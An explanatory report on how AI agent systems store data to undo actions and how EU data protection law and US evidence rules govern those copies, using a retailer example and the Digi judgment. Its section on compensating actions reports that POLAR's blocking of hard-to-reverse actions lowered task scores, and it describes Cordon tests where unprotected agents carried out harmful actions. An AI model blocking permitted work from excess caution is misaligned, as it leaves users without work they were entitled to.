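# Rollback records of AI agent actions and legal duties to delete data

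## What is a rollback record, and why do duties to delete and to keep both apply to it?

A rollback record is stored data that lets a computer system reverse an action. When a program changes an address in a customer database, the new address normally replaces the old one, and the system can restore the old one only if it first saved a copy, which is the rollback record. In most business systems, that copy is also information about a real person, who may have a legal right to have it deleted. But record-keeping laws and the rules of US lawsuits can require the company to keep the same data.

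Databases and backups have always held copies, so the problem is older than artificial intelligence, but AI agents make it more pressing because they change records on their own and in bulk. An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to reason about a task and carry it out. It does this by calling tools, which are other software such as a database, a mail account or a payment service. Many agents also carry stored information from one task to the next. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works relevant to such agents and noted which stages of handling stored information each work covered. Of these, 269 covered retrieval and 88 covered auditing. Only 27 offered any way to roll something back, and that count includes operations as different as correcting a stored fact and undoing a payment. The survey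 describes research literature, not commercial products, but it suggests that agent designers have thought much more about accumulating data than about reversing what an agent did with it.

### Copies for undoing and logs for checking

Suppose a retailer sells in both the EU and the US. On day 0, its AI agent searches the customer database for duplicates and merges records that appear to belong to the same person. One merge overwrites the address of Ana, a customer in the EU. The system saves the old data before each change, and the retailer keeps these copies for 30 days.

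Each copy is a before-image, a piece of data as it stood just before a change or deletion. Ana's consists of her old address and a note of the record and field it came from. The retailer could instead have taken a snapshot, which is a copy of a whole system or file set at one moment. Snapshots are simple to make, but restoring the database to its state on the morning of day 0 would also wipe out every correct change since then. The snapshot would also hold the data of all customers, including those whose records the agent never touched. The 30 days are the undo window, after which the copies are gone and the retailer can no longer use them to reverse the merge.

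Some actions can't be undone by restoring old data. If the agent has charged a customer twice, restoring an old copy of the database won't return the money. The retailer needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets the first, which in this case is a refund. The system must then store the details needed for the refund, including the customer, the amount and the payment it relates to, and these details are also a rollback record with information about a person.

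An audit log instead records who or what did which action and when, so that people can explain and check the action later. The entry for Ana might show that at 14:02 on day 0 the merge agent, in a job started by a named employee, combined records 5512 and 8830 and changed the field "delivery address". A manager can see from this who acted and on whose authority, which is enough for most checks. An operator couldn't use the entry to reverse the merge, because it doesn't contain the old street name. A company can therefore often remove the content from its audit log and still have a good log, but removing the content from a before-image would make it useless.

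The separation has limits. An auditor checking whether the agent replaced a correct address with a wrong one has to see both. A log of the full text passing between an agent and its tools will contain the address whether or not anyone needs it there. Even the thin entry contains a customer's record number, which matters legally.

### Personal data and who answers for it

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) covers personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. An identification number can be enough to make a person identifiable. So as long as the retailer can look up who customer 5512 is, its audit entry is personal data just like the before-image, even though the entry reveals far less. The regulation counts storage as "processing", so the retailer has to justify keeping a before-image for 30 days even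 if no one opens it. The regulation also covers companies outside the EU that offer goods to people in it, so it can apply to the retailer wherever its head office is.

Most of the duties fall on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. Here the retailer is the controller, and a cloud company that runs the agent and stores the before-images on the retailer's instructions is a processor. The agent is neither, because both definitions cover only people and organisations. The retailer therefore cannot pass responsibility for the copies to the agent that made them.

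EU governments are renegotiating parts of these rules. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook*, a press release of 21 October 2026, announced the member states' position on a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council wants to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation (separating data from the information that would identify the person). This is an opening position for talks with the European Parliament and does not by itself change any company's duties.

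### Storage limitation and the right to erasure

Two rules directly affect how long a before-image may exist. The first is storage limitation, in Article 5(1)(e), which lets a controller keep personal data in a form that identifies people only as long as its purposes require. The controller may keep the data longer, with safeguards, for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics. *How long should personal data be held*, guidance from the Irish Data Protection Commission, confirms that the GDPR sets no specific retention periods for different types of data. The length of a 30-day undo window therefore does not by itself make it lawful or unlawful. The retailer must be able to show why it needs 30 days and not seven. Under the GDPR, it must also tell customers how long it will store their data, or what criteria it uses to decide.

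Storage limitation binds the retailer whether or not anyone complains. The right to erasure, in Article 17, gives the individual a means of forcing the matter. A person can obtain erasure if at least one of six grounds applies:

- (a) the controller no longer needs the data for the purposes for which it collected or otherwise processed them;
- (b) the person withdraws the consent on which the processing rests, and no other legal ground supports it;
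- (c) the person objects to the processing and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds, or the person objects to direct marketing, in which case no weighing of interests takes place;
- (d) the controller processed the data unlawfully;
- (e) EU or member state law obliges the controller to erase the data;
- (f) the controller collected the data while offering an online service to a child on the basis of consent.

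Even where a ground applies, the right gives way to the extent that processing is necessary for one of five things:

- (a) exercising freedom of expression and information;
- (b) complying with a legal obligation under EU or member state law, or carrying out a task in the public interest or under official authority;
- (c) public interest in the area of public health;
- (d) archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, if erasure would make that work impossible or seriously impair it;
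- (e) establishing, exercising or defending legal claims.

The exceptions do not include undoing a software error. A retailer that wants to keep a before-image after an erasure request must argue either that no ground for erasure applies to that copy, perhaps because the retailer still needs it, or that one of the five exceptions fits. The phrase "to the extent" also limits how much data an exception covers. A tax law that requires the retailer to keep an invoice would not justify keeping the customer's browsing history.

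Controllers do not always take that care. *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) is a report by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the EU's national privacy regulators sit. It covers a 2025 exercise in which 32 authorities examined how organisations handle erasure and 764 controllers replied. Some controllers applied the exceptions automatically, without looking at the individual case. Inexperience may partly explain this. Most of the controllers had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, and seventeen authorities found controllers whose procedure for such requests was missing, incomplete or neglected.

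Article 12(3) of the GDPR requires the controller to tell the person what it has done about their request without undue delay, and at the latest one month after receiving it. The controller may take two more months if the complexity and number of requests make this necessary, but it must announce the extension, with reasons, within the first month. If it refuses the request, it has the same month to explain why and tell the person that they can complain to a regulator or go to court. The one-month limit applies to reporting back, while Article 17 requires the erasure itself "without undue delay" and sets no fixed number of days or months.

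Article 18 provides a middle course between keeping data and erasing them, called restriction of processing. The controller keeps storing the data but may otherwise use them only with the person's consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights or for important reasons of public interest. A person can demand restriction in certain situations, for example while the two sides dispute the data's accuracy. The EDPB also suggests restriction when a controller needs time to decide whether it must grant an erasure request.

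Erasing data tends to create a record of the erasure. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for demonstrating that it follows the data protection principles, and the EDPB lists as a good practice using software that automatically generates a record as proof of each deletion. A retailer that deletes everything about Ana, including any record of the deletion, will struggle to prove that it complied.

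### Evidence in US lawsuits

In a US civil lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents and data before trial, a process known as discovery. A company therefore has to retain, review and produce evidence that may harm its own case, and courts can impose sanctions if it lets that evidence disappear. Gross argues in *A Safe Harbor from Spoliation Sanctions* that the threat of such sanctions drives companies to keep far more electronic data than they should. A litigation hold is the suspension of normal deletion for data that may be evidence. *Notes on 2006 amendments to FRCP 37(f) (now 37(e))*, the official commentary on a change to the federal rules of civil procedure, describes one aspect of a hold as intervening in the routine operation of an information system when a lawsuit is pending or reasonably anticipated. The duty to preserve evidence can thus begin before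 anyone files a complaint. Courts developed this duty through their own decisions, and the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) explains that Rule 37(e), which concerns sanctions for lost electronic data, leaves it in place. For the retailer, a hold means that someone must find the scheduled job that deletes before-images on day 30 and stop it, at least for the relevant records.

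### The retailer's four days

When the agent runs the merge on day 0, the retailer creates thousands of extra copies of personal data solely so that it can undo the merge later. It needs to know whether the law permits this and whether it can justify keeping the copies for 30 days. It also needs to know whether any law requires it to keep a record of the changes for longer, and if so, whether a minimal audit log would be enough or the log must include the old addresses.

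Ana asks for erasure on day 10. The retailer can delete her live record that afternoon, but her old address remains in the before-images and perhaps also in a snapshot, the agent's stored memory and the cloud company's servers. Does her request cover all of these copies? Regulators reported in 2026 that controllers handle backups inconsistently. The before-image will expire on day 30, and the retailer has until about day 40 to report back to Ana, so it may be tempted to wait. Whether those twenty days would be "undue delay" is a separate question, as is whether the retailer could satisfy her request sooner by scrambling the copy or removing her name from it.

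On day 20 the retailer discovers that the merge went wrong for 4,000 customers and must be reversed. It kept the before-images for this purpose. If Ana's is still in the set, restoring the whole set will recreate data that the retailer erased ten days earlier. To leave her out, the operator must know that she asked for erasure, but a list of people who have asked for erasure is itself a record about them. This raises the question of how little the list can contain and still work.

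On day 25, a US customer sues over the faulty merge. The before-images show what each record looked like before the agent altered it, so they are likely evidence, and the retailer's system will delete them in five days. The retailer has to decide whether to preserve the entire set or only the part that concerns this customer. If it has not yet removed Ana's old address, it must also decide whether a stranger's lawsuit in another country is a reason to keep it. Article 17 leaves this open to argument. Its exception for legal obligations covers only those under EU or member state law, while the text of its exception for legal claims has no such limit.

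## How do agent systems undo actions, and what data do they store to do it?

When the retailer's agent merges customer records, it changes the customer database and may also write a report of its changes to a file on the machine where it runs. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same example to show why undoing an agent's work is difficult. If an operator restores only the file, the report no longer matches the database. The database may belong to a service that offers no undo function, and the operator cannot undo an email the agent has sent. Agent systems therefore combine several methods, each storing different data. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as a return to a checkpoint, or saved state, plus compensating actions for anything that has already taken effect.

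### Before-images in a database

Planarian is a research system that sits between an agent and its tools. When the agent asks to change a database, a relay program turns the request into three steps:

1. It copies the current values of the affected rows into a separate table.
2. It makes the change that the agent asked for.
3. It records the keys (identifying values) of the rows that the change affected.

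The database runs all three as one transaction, so all of them take effect or none does, and no change can go through without its before-image. To undo a change, Planarian writes the old values back and deletes any rows the agent added. It undoes multiple changes in reverse order, because later changes may depend on earlier ones. It rejects any request it can't make reversible.

An agent system can undo an addition with only the record's key, but it needs the old content to undo a change or deletion. Planarian saves row values, so its before-image of Ana's record (the copy made before a change) could include her name, phone number and email address even though the agent changed only her delivery address. A design that saved individual fields would store less. Planarian keeps these copies in a database table, so an ordinary backup of that database would copy them again.

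Saving before-images takes little time. Guo and colleagues recorded an agent's requests in 50 database tasks and replayed them with and without Planarian. The tasks took 3% longer with Planarian, including rollbacks and a snapshot after every request. A company will therefore need a reason other than speed to keep fewer before-images.

Planarian's guarantee assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent is working on, which isn't true of a retailer's customer database. If a customer corrects her address on day 5 and the retailer then restores the value from day 0, it overwrites her correction. Restoring the row also doesn't bring back a parcel that has already gone to the wrong house.

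### Snapshots of files and running programs

Planarian uses snapshots to restore everything on the agent's own machine. The agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. Planarian freezes the sandbox, saves the memory of the running programs, takes a snapshot of the files, records the agent's place in its sequence of database requests, and resumes the programs. A rollback reverses the database requests made after the snapshot, then restores the files and programs.

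The file snapshot is fast because it copies nothing at first. When a program later changes or deletes a file, the file system leaves the old content in place for as long as a snapshot refers to it. Deleting a customer's file from the live system therefore doesn't remove it from earlier snapshots. The saved memory can reveal more, since it contains whatever the programs were handling when it was saved. For example, an agent looking for duplicates might have loaded every customer's records, including records it never changed.

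After the first full copy, Planarian saves only the memory that has changed since the previous checkpoint. This takes less space, but restoring a checkpoint requires every earlier one back to the last full copy. If an operator deletes one of these because it contains a person's data, the operator can no longer restore the later checkpoints that depend on it.

In a test on nine system administration tasks, Guo and colleagues took a snapshot after every tool call. This added 1% to the running time, compared with 20% for a method that made a full copy each time. On 16 software configuration tasks, the snapshots added under 3% and the full copies added 59%. This low overhead makes constant snapshots practical, and hundreds of them may then contain the same person's data.

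*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context as well as its files. The context is the text the language model works from, including its instructions, its earlier outputs and the results from its tools. AgentRewind saves a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a summary of what went wrong. The system then restores the files and context to that checkpoint and adds the summary, so that the agent doesn't repeat its mistake.

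On 82 engineering tasks, the AI model GPT-5.4 succeeded in 62.2% when it carried on after errors without rewinding and in 87.8% with AgentRewind. Success fell to 43.9% when the researchers restored the context but not the changed files, and to 51.2% when they restored both but left out the summary. A partial undo can therefore work worse than not rewinding at all. Zhuang and colleagues built these tasks themselves, and the agent learned after each failed attempt which requirement it had missed. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%.

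The summary matters for privacy because the system deliberately keeps it after a rollback. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and describes a structured memory, stored outside the checkpoints, that holds facts about the environment, a history of attempts and an analysis of the last failure. A lesson from engineering work may be harmless, for example that a certain setting overwrites the source files. But an agent that merges customer records might note that two people at the same address have different dates of birth, and undoing the merge would not delete that note.

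AgentRewind can restore only the files in the agent's workspace, so it can't reverse network requests or changes in outside services. Restoring the agent's own state doesn't always fix a failure, either. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs and judged that it would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. These numbers are only a rough guide to agents that edit customer records, because a language model did the labelling and most of the runs were attempts to answer questions.

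### Keeping a stack of executed actions

A system can also save the earlier state of only the things it changes. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that repair faults in cloud computing systems. STRATUS records the current state before a repair. As the repair agent works, STRATUS puts each action on a stack with the type of resource it changed and that resource's previous state. In one example, the agent deletes a running program and then changes a service's configuration twice. To undo this, a separate undo agent takes entries off the top of the stack, reversing the second configuration change, then the first, and finally restoring the program.

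STRATUS groups up to 20 commands into a transaction. After each transaction, it calculates a severity score from the number of alerts, broken service commitments and lost capacity. If the score has not risen, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses the whole transaction. In one example, a faulty update raises the score from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15.

With this method, STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents on two benchmark suites. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research in the area, lists several other agent systems reportedly used in live operations, but gives only the benchmark result for STRATUS. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when applications have internal state or interact with outside systems. Their proof that STRATUS never leaves the system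 worse off assumes that the undo restores the earlier state exactly.

The stack holds less personal data than a full snapshot because it covers only the resources that the agent touched. STRATUS refuses destructive commands that it can't reverse, or replaces them with reversible ones, and its tools move a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. This is sensible when an agent is repairing a server, but if the retailer used the same tool to handle erasure requests, the customer's file would still exist on the backup volume.

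The severity score would also not help the retailer much. A wrong delivery address sets off no alert and takes no server offline, so all 4,000 bad merges would pass a check of this kind. The retailer would need to test whether the merged records belong to the same person, and would have to do so while the old states were still available.

### Compensating actions

Some changes take effect at once in a system the agent's operator doesn't control. For these, agent researchers have returned to the saga, a pattern Garcia-Molina and Salem published in 1987 for long-running database work. A saga splits a long job into steps T1, T2, T3 and so on, each of which takes effect by itself, and pairs each step with a compensating action C1, C2, C3. If T3 fails, the system runs C2 and then C1. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes how SagaLLM, a 2025 agent system, prepares the compensating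 actions while it plans the job.

Suppose the retailer's agent reserves a product, charges the customer's card and then fails to book a courier. It refunds the card and releases the product. The customer's bank statement and the retailer's accounts now show both the payment and the refund, because compensation adds a new record and leaves the old one in place. The system must keep the details it needs for the refund until the job is finished.

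Kang and colleagues sort actions into five grades:

- actions with an exact inverse;
- actions that can be reversed only while some condition holds;
- actions that can be offset at a loss, such as a cancellation fee;
- actions that use something up for good;
- actions with an effect outside the system.

Their program looks for a sequence of steps that would undo a proposed action, scores the sequence by its weakest step, and blocks the action if the score is too low. This avoids some mistakes but also stops useful work. The researchers tested six AI models in three types of customer service, and average task scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations. In retail, the strongest model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. A shop can't simply forbid its agent to do anything irreversible, because much of what customers ask for is hard to reverse.

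Combining compensation with snapshots creates another problem. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent restored to an earlier state may repeat a payment that has already gone through. Ordinary software prevents this by giving each request a key, so that the payment service can detect a repeat. A language model writes a new request each time, and the second request may not have the same key as the first. Ding and colleagues describe a remedy in which the system records irreversible effects and consults that record when it restores a checkpoint. The record of the payment must therefore survive the rollback. A system needs a similar record to restore old data without bringing back what a customer has had erased.

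Compensation also depends on other people's cooperation. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that the administrators of a messaging channel could withdraw harmful messages that an agent had sent, but nobody can undo a physical injury caused by a robot. The retailer can only partly undo an ordinary email, because it can send a correction but can't make the recipient forget what the first message revealed.

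### Holding messages until a check

The remaining method delays an action until it has been checked. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's whole task as one transaction. The agent reads and edits a shadow copy of the files, leaving the real ones unchanged. Messages and other outward actions wait in an outbox. At the end, Cordon checks the whole task. If it passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the approved messages. If it fails, Cordon discards the changes and cancels the messages.

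Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single step shows. For example, an agent investigating a fault reads a log that contains a secret access key, summarises the log and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, but the message may give away the key. Cordon can detect this because it records what earlier information went into each later piece.

An outbox entry includes the destination, a link to the message's content, links to the information behind it, the permission status and a key that prevents the system from sending it twice. If the retailer's agent prepares 4,000 emails to confirm new addresses, the system will hold 4,000 names and addresses while the emails wait to be sent. The shadow copy can contain much more, because to run a command, Cordon copies the agent's working folder into a temporary one, leaving out only certain bulky technical directories.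 If the working folder contains an export of the customer database, Cordon copies that too.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Existing types of safeguard stopped 14 and noticed five more only afterwards, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon addresses, so it may miss harmful actions elsewhere. In a separate test with five failed tasks, each run three times, Cordon left no unwanted changes in the files. Two standard commands of Git, a widely used version control program, typically left 73.

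When a reviewer approved every risky task, the average time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. The delay would be much longer for a retailer whose staff took an hour to look at the outbox. Holding an action helps only if the check finds the error before the action is released. The retailer discovers its faulty merge on day 20, almost three weeks after any confirmation emails would have reached customers.

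### How much research covers undo

Ding and colleagues started with 97 works and expanded the collection to 435 through fifteen rounds of searching. Twenty-seven of these works covered rollback. A work could have several labels. One person did the main labelling, and a second independently labelled 236 works.

The two often disagreed about rollback, agreeing on only 11 of the 19 works in the sample that at least one of them had marked. The true figure could therefore be several works higher or lower than 27, as the researchers say, but there would still be far more works on retrieval. The searches don't easily explain the gap either, because many of them were specifically for work on rollback, deletion and related subjects.

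The total combines three abilities: reversing a change to the agent's own stored information, compensating for a half-finished job, and undoing an effect in the outside world. Ding and colleagues believe that the last is rarer than the total suggests, but they do not count it separately. The survey ends in June 2026, so it does not include Planarian. An agent that works on an ordinary database may also benefit from that database's recovery functions, even if no paper on agents mentions them.

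None of the 27 works reported how often recovery succeeded after data had become corrupted, or what resources it required. The AgentRewind experiments come close to measuring this. Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs in which the agent was stuck and let it try again from the same point. It completed 30% of them when it could rewind and 8% when it could only continue.

### How long the records last

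Many agent tools keep records that can undo only some of an agent's actions. According to Guo and colleagues, the checkpoints of LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, save the conversation and a job's progress but can't restore files or outside services. OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, can restore some local files. E2B, which provides sandboxes, can restore files and running programs but not a remote database. A retailer that relied only on LangChain's checkpoints could be storing customers' data from old conversations without being able to reverse any merges.

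Some tools are also built so that their records only grow. *MatOS* (2026) describes how DeepSeek Harness, a system for running agents, recovers from interruptions by replaying an append-only log, to which the software adds entries without changing the old ones. Ding and colleagues note that another design of this type can reproduce any earlier state exactly, but that its log grows without limit and has no process for clearing old entries.

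How long a system needs its records depends on who may ask for the undo and when. The methods above imply very different periods:

| Method | What the system holds | When it no longer needs this for undo |
|---|---|---|
| Agent returns to its own checkpoint (AgentRewind) | Workspace files and the text of the agent's work | When the agent's run ends |
| Automatic undo from a stack (STRATUS) | Earlier state of each changed resource | When a group of at most 20 commands passes its check or the undo is complete |
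| Outbox (Cordon) | Messages, destinations and links to their sources | When it releases or cancels the message, except for the details that prevent a second sending |
| Rollback at a user's request (Planarian) | Before-images, files and program memory | When the operator no longer offers the undo |
| Compensating action | Details of the person and the transaction | When a refund or cancellation is no longer possible |

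An agent that checks its own work could discard most of these records within minutes or hours. The retailer's 30-day period is meant to give staff and customers time to notice mistakes the agent missed. The retailer needs the before-images of the merged records for this, but not the saved program memory, the temporary folders or the full text of the agent's work. It could delete those as soon as the job is finished, unless another duty requires it to keep them.

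## Does data protection law allow copies kept only so that an agent's actions can be undone?

The GDPR allows a company to keep copies to undo an agent's mistakes if it can show that it still needs them for that purpose. This permission follows from duties to protect data and correct errors, and from a 2022 judgment about a Hungarian telecoms company that copied customer records to fix a fault, though it is not explicit in any article. The same judgment limits how long such copies may be kept, and a customer's erasure request can end the need for a particular copy sooner.

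### Duties that favour keeping a copy

Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to secure personal data in proportion to the risk. One of the measures it lists is the ability to restore access to personal data promptly after a "physical or technical incident". When the retailer's agent overwrites 4,000 correct addresses, the retailer loses access to them, and the before-images would restore them. Whether a bad merge counts as a technical incident is debatable, because the article doesn't define the phrase and the database keeps running normally. Article 5(1)(f) is broader and requires protection against "accidental loss, destruction or damage", which describes the overwriting of a correct address fairly well.

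The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) also supports keeping the copies. It requires the retailer to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. After a bad merge, the quickest way to correct 4,000 addresses is to restore the old ones. Without copies, the retailer would have to ask the customers, and the merge may have left it with the wrong contact details for some of them.

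Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into a system from the start, though they may consider the cost and the state of the technology. Planarian's before-images slowed its database tasks only slightly, so a retailer could hardly argue that undo is too expensive. But the article also requires default settings that limit how much data a system processes and how long it stores that data, so it supports an undo function that saves little data and deletes it automatically.

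### What the Spanish and UK regulators say about agents

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, explains how these duties apply to agents in its guide *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). In discussing the risks of automated actions, the AEPD tells organisations to make certain agent actions reversible by design. In its later list of possible measures, it advises them only to "assess the need" for ways to reverse certain actions, for example where an agent can modify personal data. The retailer can cite the guide in support of an undo function, but the guide doesn't require one.

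The AEPD also suggests human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments. If a person approved every merge, the retailer might need fewer copies. But the AEPD warns that supervisors tend to accept what an automated system proposes, and an employee clicking through thousands of merges would probably miss errors.

The guide is firmer about stored data. The AEPD treats activity logs as a kind of memory, alongside the information the agent uses for its work, and says organisations must design both so that people can exercise all their GDPR rights, including erasure and restriction. It lists excessive retention among the threats and recommends strict time limits for each category of data, without proposing a number of days. Before-images contain the same kind of personal data as logs, so a company would struggle to justify treating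 them less strictly.

Some of the AEPD's other recommendations call for more storage. It wants organisations to be able to trace which data an agent used at each step and to repeat a decision with the same inputs. To reduce the conflict, it suggests that a component serving several business tasks, such as the language model, log only each request's source and type. The content could go into a separate log for each task, under the controller's own rules. The retailer would then have fewer places to search when Ana asks for erasure.

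The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the UK's version of the GDPR, published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. The ICO's *Introduction* states that reports in this series "are not guidance or formal regulatory expectations", so a company can't treat the report as approval. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*, a legal blog post, suggests that the report may still indicate the regulator's future approach.

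In its chapter *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO expects that reduced human oversight may let harms continue for longer before anyone notices and corrects them. This favours keeping undo copies for longer. But the ICO also says that organisations shouldn't give agents access to information just because it might be useful in the future, and a company that stores copies only for that reason would face the same objection. The ICO's *Innovation opportunities* lists as research topics how much personal data organisations need to store to govern agents and how they can correct errors, so the ICO evidently considers both questions unsettled.

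### The Digi case

The closest judgment on copies kept for repairs is *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts. Digi was one of Hungary's leading internet and television providers. After a technical failure affected one of its servers in April 2018, it copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a new database for testing and correcting errors, then forgot to delete the copy.

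On 23 September 2019 Digi learned that an "ethical hacker", someone who looks for security flaws to report them, had gained access to personal data on about 322,000 people. The hacker told Digi about the flaw and sent a line from the test database as proof. Digi fixed the flaw, deleted the test database and reported the breach to the Hungarian data protection authority two days later.

The authority fined Digi 100 million forints, about €248,000, in May 2020. It found that Digi had broken the storage limitation rule by keeping the copy for nearly 18 months without a purpose. It found that Digi had also broken the purpose limitation rule, which bars a controller from using data in a way incompatible with its reasons for collecting them. Digi challenged the decision in a Budapest court, which asked the CJEU how to interpret the two rules.

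Digi argued that the copy had the same purpose as the original data, because it guaranteed access to subscribers' details until the errors were fixed. A company could say almost the same of before-images. The authority replied that testing and fixing errors was a separate purpose. The CJEU worked from the Budapest court's account, in which Digi had made the copy for tests and corrections, and held that storing existing data in a new database is "further processing". If the purpose of the copy differs from the original purpose, the controller must show that the two are compatible, unless the person has consented or a law provides for the new use. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists factors to consider:

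- any link between the two purposes;
- the context in which the controller collected the data, including its relationship with the people concerned;
- the nature of the data, in particular whether they are sensitive;
- the possible consequences for those people;
- safeguards such as encryption.

The court saw a specific link in Digi's case because errors in the subscriber database could harm the service customers had contracted for, and customers could expect the company to deal with those errors. The file contained no sign that the data were sensitive, that the copying had harmed anyone or that safeguards were missing, but the court left the Budapest judges to check this. It concluded that purpose limitation doesn't prevent a company from making such a copy if the copy's purpose is compatible with the purpose for which the data were collected.

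The court was stricter about how long data may be kept. It held that a controller must be able to demonstrate that it keeps data only for as long as the original or further purpose requires, and must erase the data once it has achieved that purpose. Digi said it had kept the test database by oversight, but the court held that this made no difference.

According to Halász's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the Budapest court found in March 2023 that Digi had been entitled to make the copy but had kept it too long. The court annulled the fine and sent the case back to the authority. Hungary's supreme court declined to hear Digi's appeal, and in June 2023 the authority imposed a new fine of 80 million forints.

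That sum is a poor guide to the fine for keeping a copy too long, because the authority also considered other failings. According to Halász, these were inadequate encryption, missing security tests and a repairable vulnerability that had been known for nine years. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Digi Telecommunications and Services Ltd* entry for the second fine cites the articles on lawful processing and security, but not the one on storage limitation.

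### Applying the judgment to before-images

*Is making a backup copy of a database lawful under the GDPR?* (Miglio, 2022) treats the Digi case as one about backup copies made for technical purposes, and the reasoning in Digi suits before-images well. A bad merge can send a customer's order to the wrong house, so being able to reverse it is clearly linked to the sale. Most customers would also expect a shop to be able to correct its own mistakes. An important difference is that Digi made its copy after something had gone wrong, whereas the retailer copies every record the agent changes in case something goes wrong.

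The retailer therefore has to define the purpose narrowly. From a purpose such as "to reverse errors in the duplicate merge of day 0", staff can work out which copies they need and when they can delete them. "In case we need the data" is too broad because it would justify keeping any copy forever. A narrow purpose also restricts other uses of the copies. For example, the retailer would have to assess separately whether it could use pairs of old and new records to train a better merging agent.

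The copies also need a legal basis under Article 6, such as performing the contract with the customer or pursuing the retailer's legitimate interests. For legitimate interests, the AEPD expects the controller to identify the interest clearly, show that it needs the data and weigh the interest against the customer's rights. Ana can object to processing on this basis, and the retailer must then justify keeping her copy individually, but the general right to object doesn't cover processing that a contract requires.

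Next, the retailer must ask whether a smaller copy would work as well. In the AEPD's example, an agent that has to find out whether an employee is on an event's guest list could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one person. Similarly, the retailer can save only the field that the agent changes, not the whole row. This matters most when the row also contains, say, a note about a customer's disability, because information about health needs an additional justification under Article 9. The copying in Digi looked acceptable partly because the case file gave no sign of sensitive data.

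### How long an undo window can last

After Digi, the retailer needs evidence of how long its staff and customers take to notice the agent's mistakes. It can't justify keeping copies for 30 days by calling that a company standard. Suppose it reviews 100 past mistakes and finds that people noticed 85 within seven days, 95 within 14 and 99 within 30. If the agent changes about the same number of records every day, a 14-day window holds twice as many copies as a seven-day window, and a 30-day window holds more than four times as many. Extending the window from seven days to 14 would let the retailer undo ten more of the 100 mistakes, while extending it from 14 to 30 would add only four.

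Whether the extra copies are justified depends on how much damage those four faults would do and whether the retailer could repair it another way. A customer can re-enter an address. But if the agent had overwritten the payment history that a lender uses to decide on loans, the customer might be unable to reconstruct it, and keeping copies for longer would be easier to defend.

Slow detection is a questionable justification for a long window, because it would let the companies with the worst checks keep copies longest. Digi forgot about its test database for well over a year and learned of the security flaw from an outsider. The AEPD says that organisations that automate their processing must automate its supervision to at least the same degree. The retailer should therefore first ask why it took until day 20 to find 4,000 bad merges. If checking a small sample each morning would have revealed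 the fault on day 2, the retailer has a weak case for keeping every customer's old data for a month.

Better checks won't catch every error. An agent may merge the records of two people who share a name and an address, and nobody may notice until one of them places an order weeks later. The ICO warns that a future agent may draw on so many sources that an error and its effects become hard to trace. A company can reasonably keep copies for longer to allow for such errors, but it should set the period according to the task, because a single period for everything its agents do would be too long for some tasks and too short for others.

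The window must also leave time for the repair. If a customer reports a suspicious merge on day 29, the retailer is unlikely to finish investigating before the copies expire on day 30. It can suspend deletion for the affected job instead of keeping all its data for 60 days. Its position would then resemble Digi's in April 2018, with a known fault and a copy needed to fix it. When the repair is complete, the retailer must delete the copies it used, even if some of the original 30 days remain. A short standard window with extensions for suspected faults is therefore easier to justify than a long window for every record, although the retailer won't be able to reverse some mistakes that are discovered late.

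### What changes when a customer asks for erasure

Ana asks for erasure on day 10, when her before-image has 20 days left to run. Before her request, the retailer could say that it needed the copy in case it had to restore her live record to its earlier state. If it has to erase the live record, there is nothing left to restore and the copy no longer has a purpose. The first ground for erasure, that the controller no longer needs the data, then applies to the before-image as well. The retailer would also have to delete it under the storage limitation rule. A before-image in a database table is usually easy to find and delete by record number. Removing one person's data from ordinary backups can be technically difficult, so whether the retailer must also edit those is a harder question.

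However, if the retailer can lawfully keep the live record, it would still have a reason to keep the before-image, though only for the fields it continues to use. For example, Ana may have an unpaid order, and the retailer may still need her address to deliver it, so a mistake in that address would matter.

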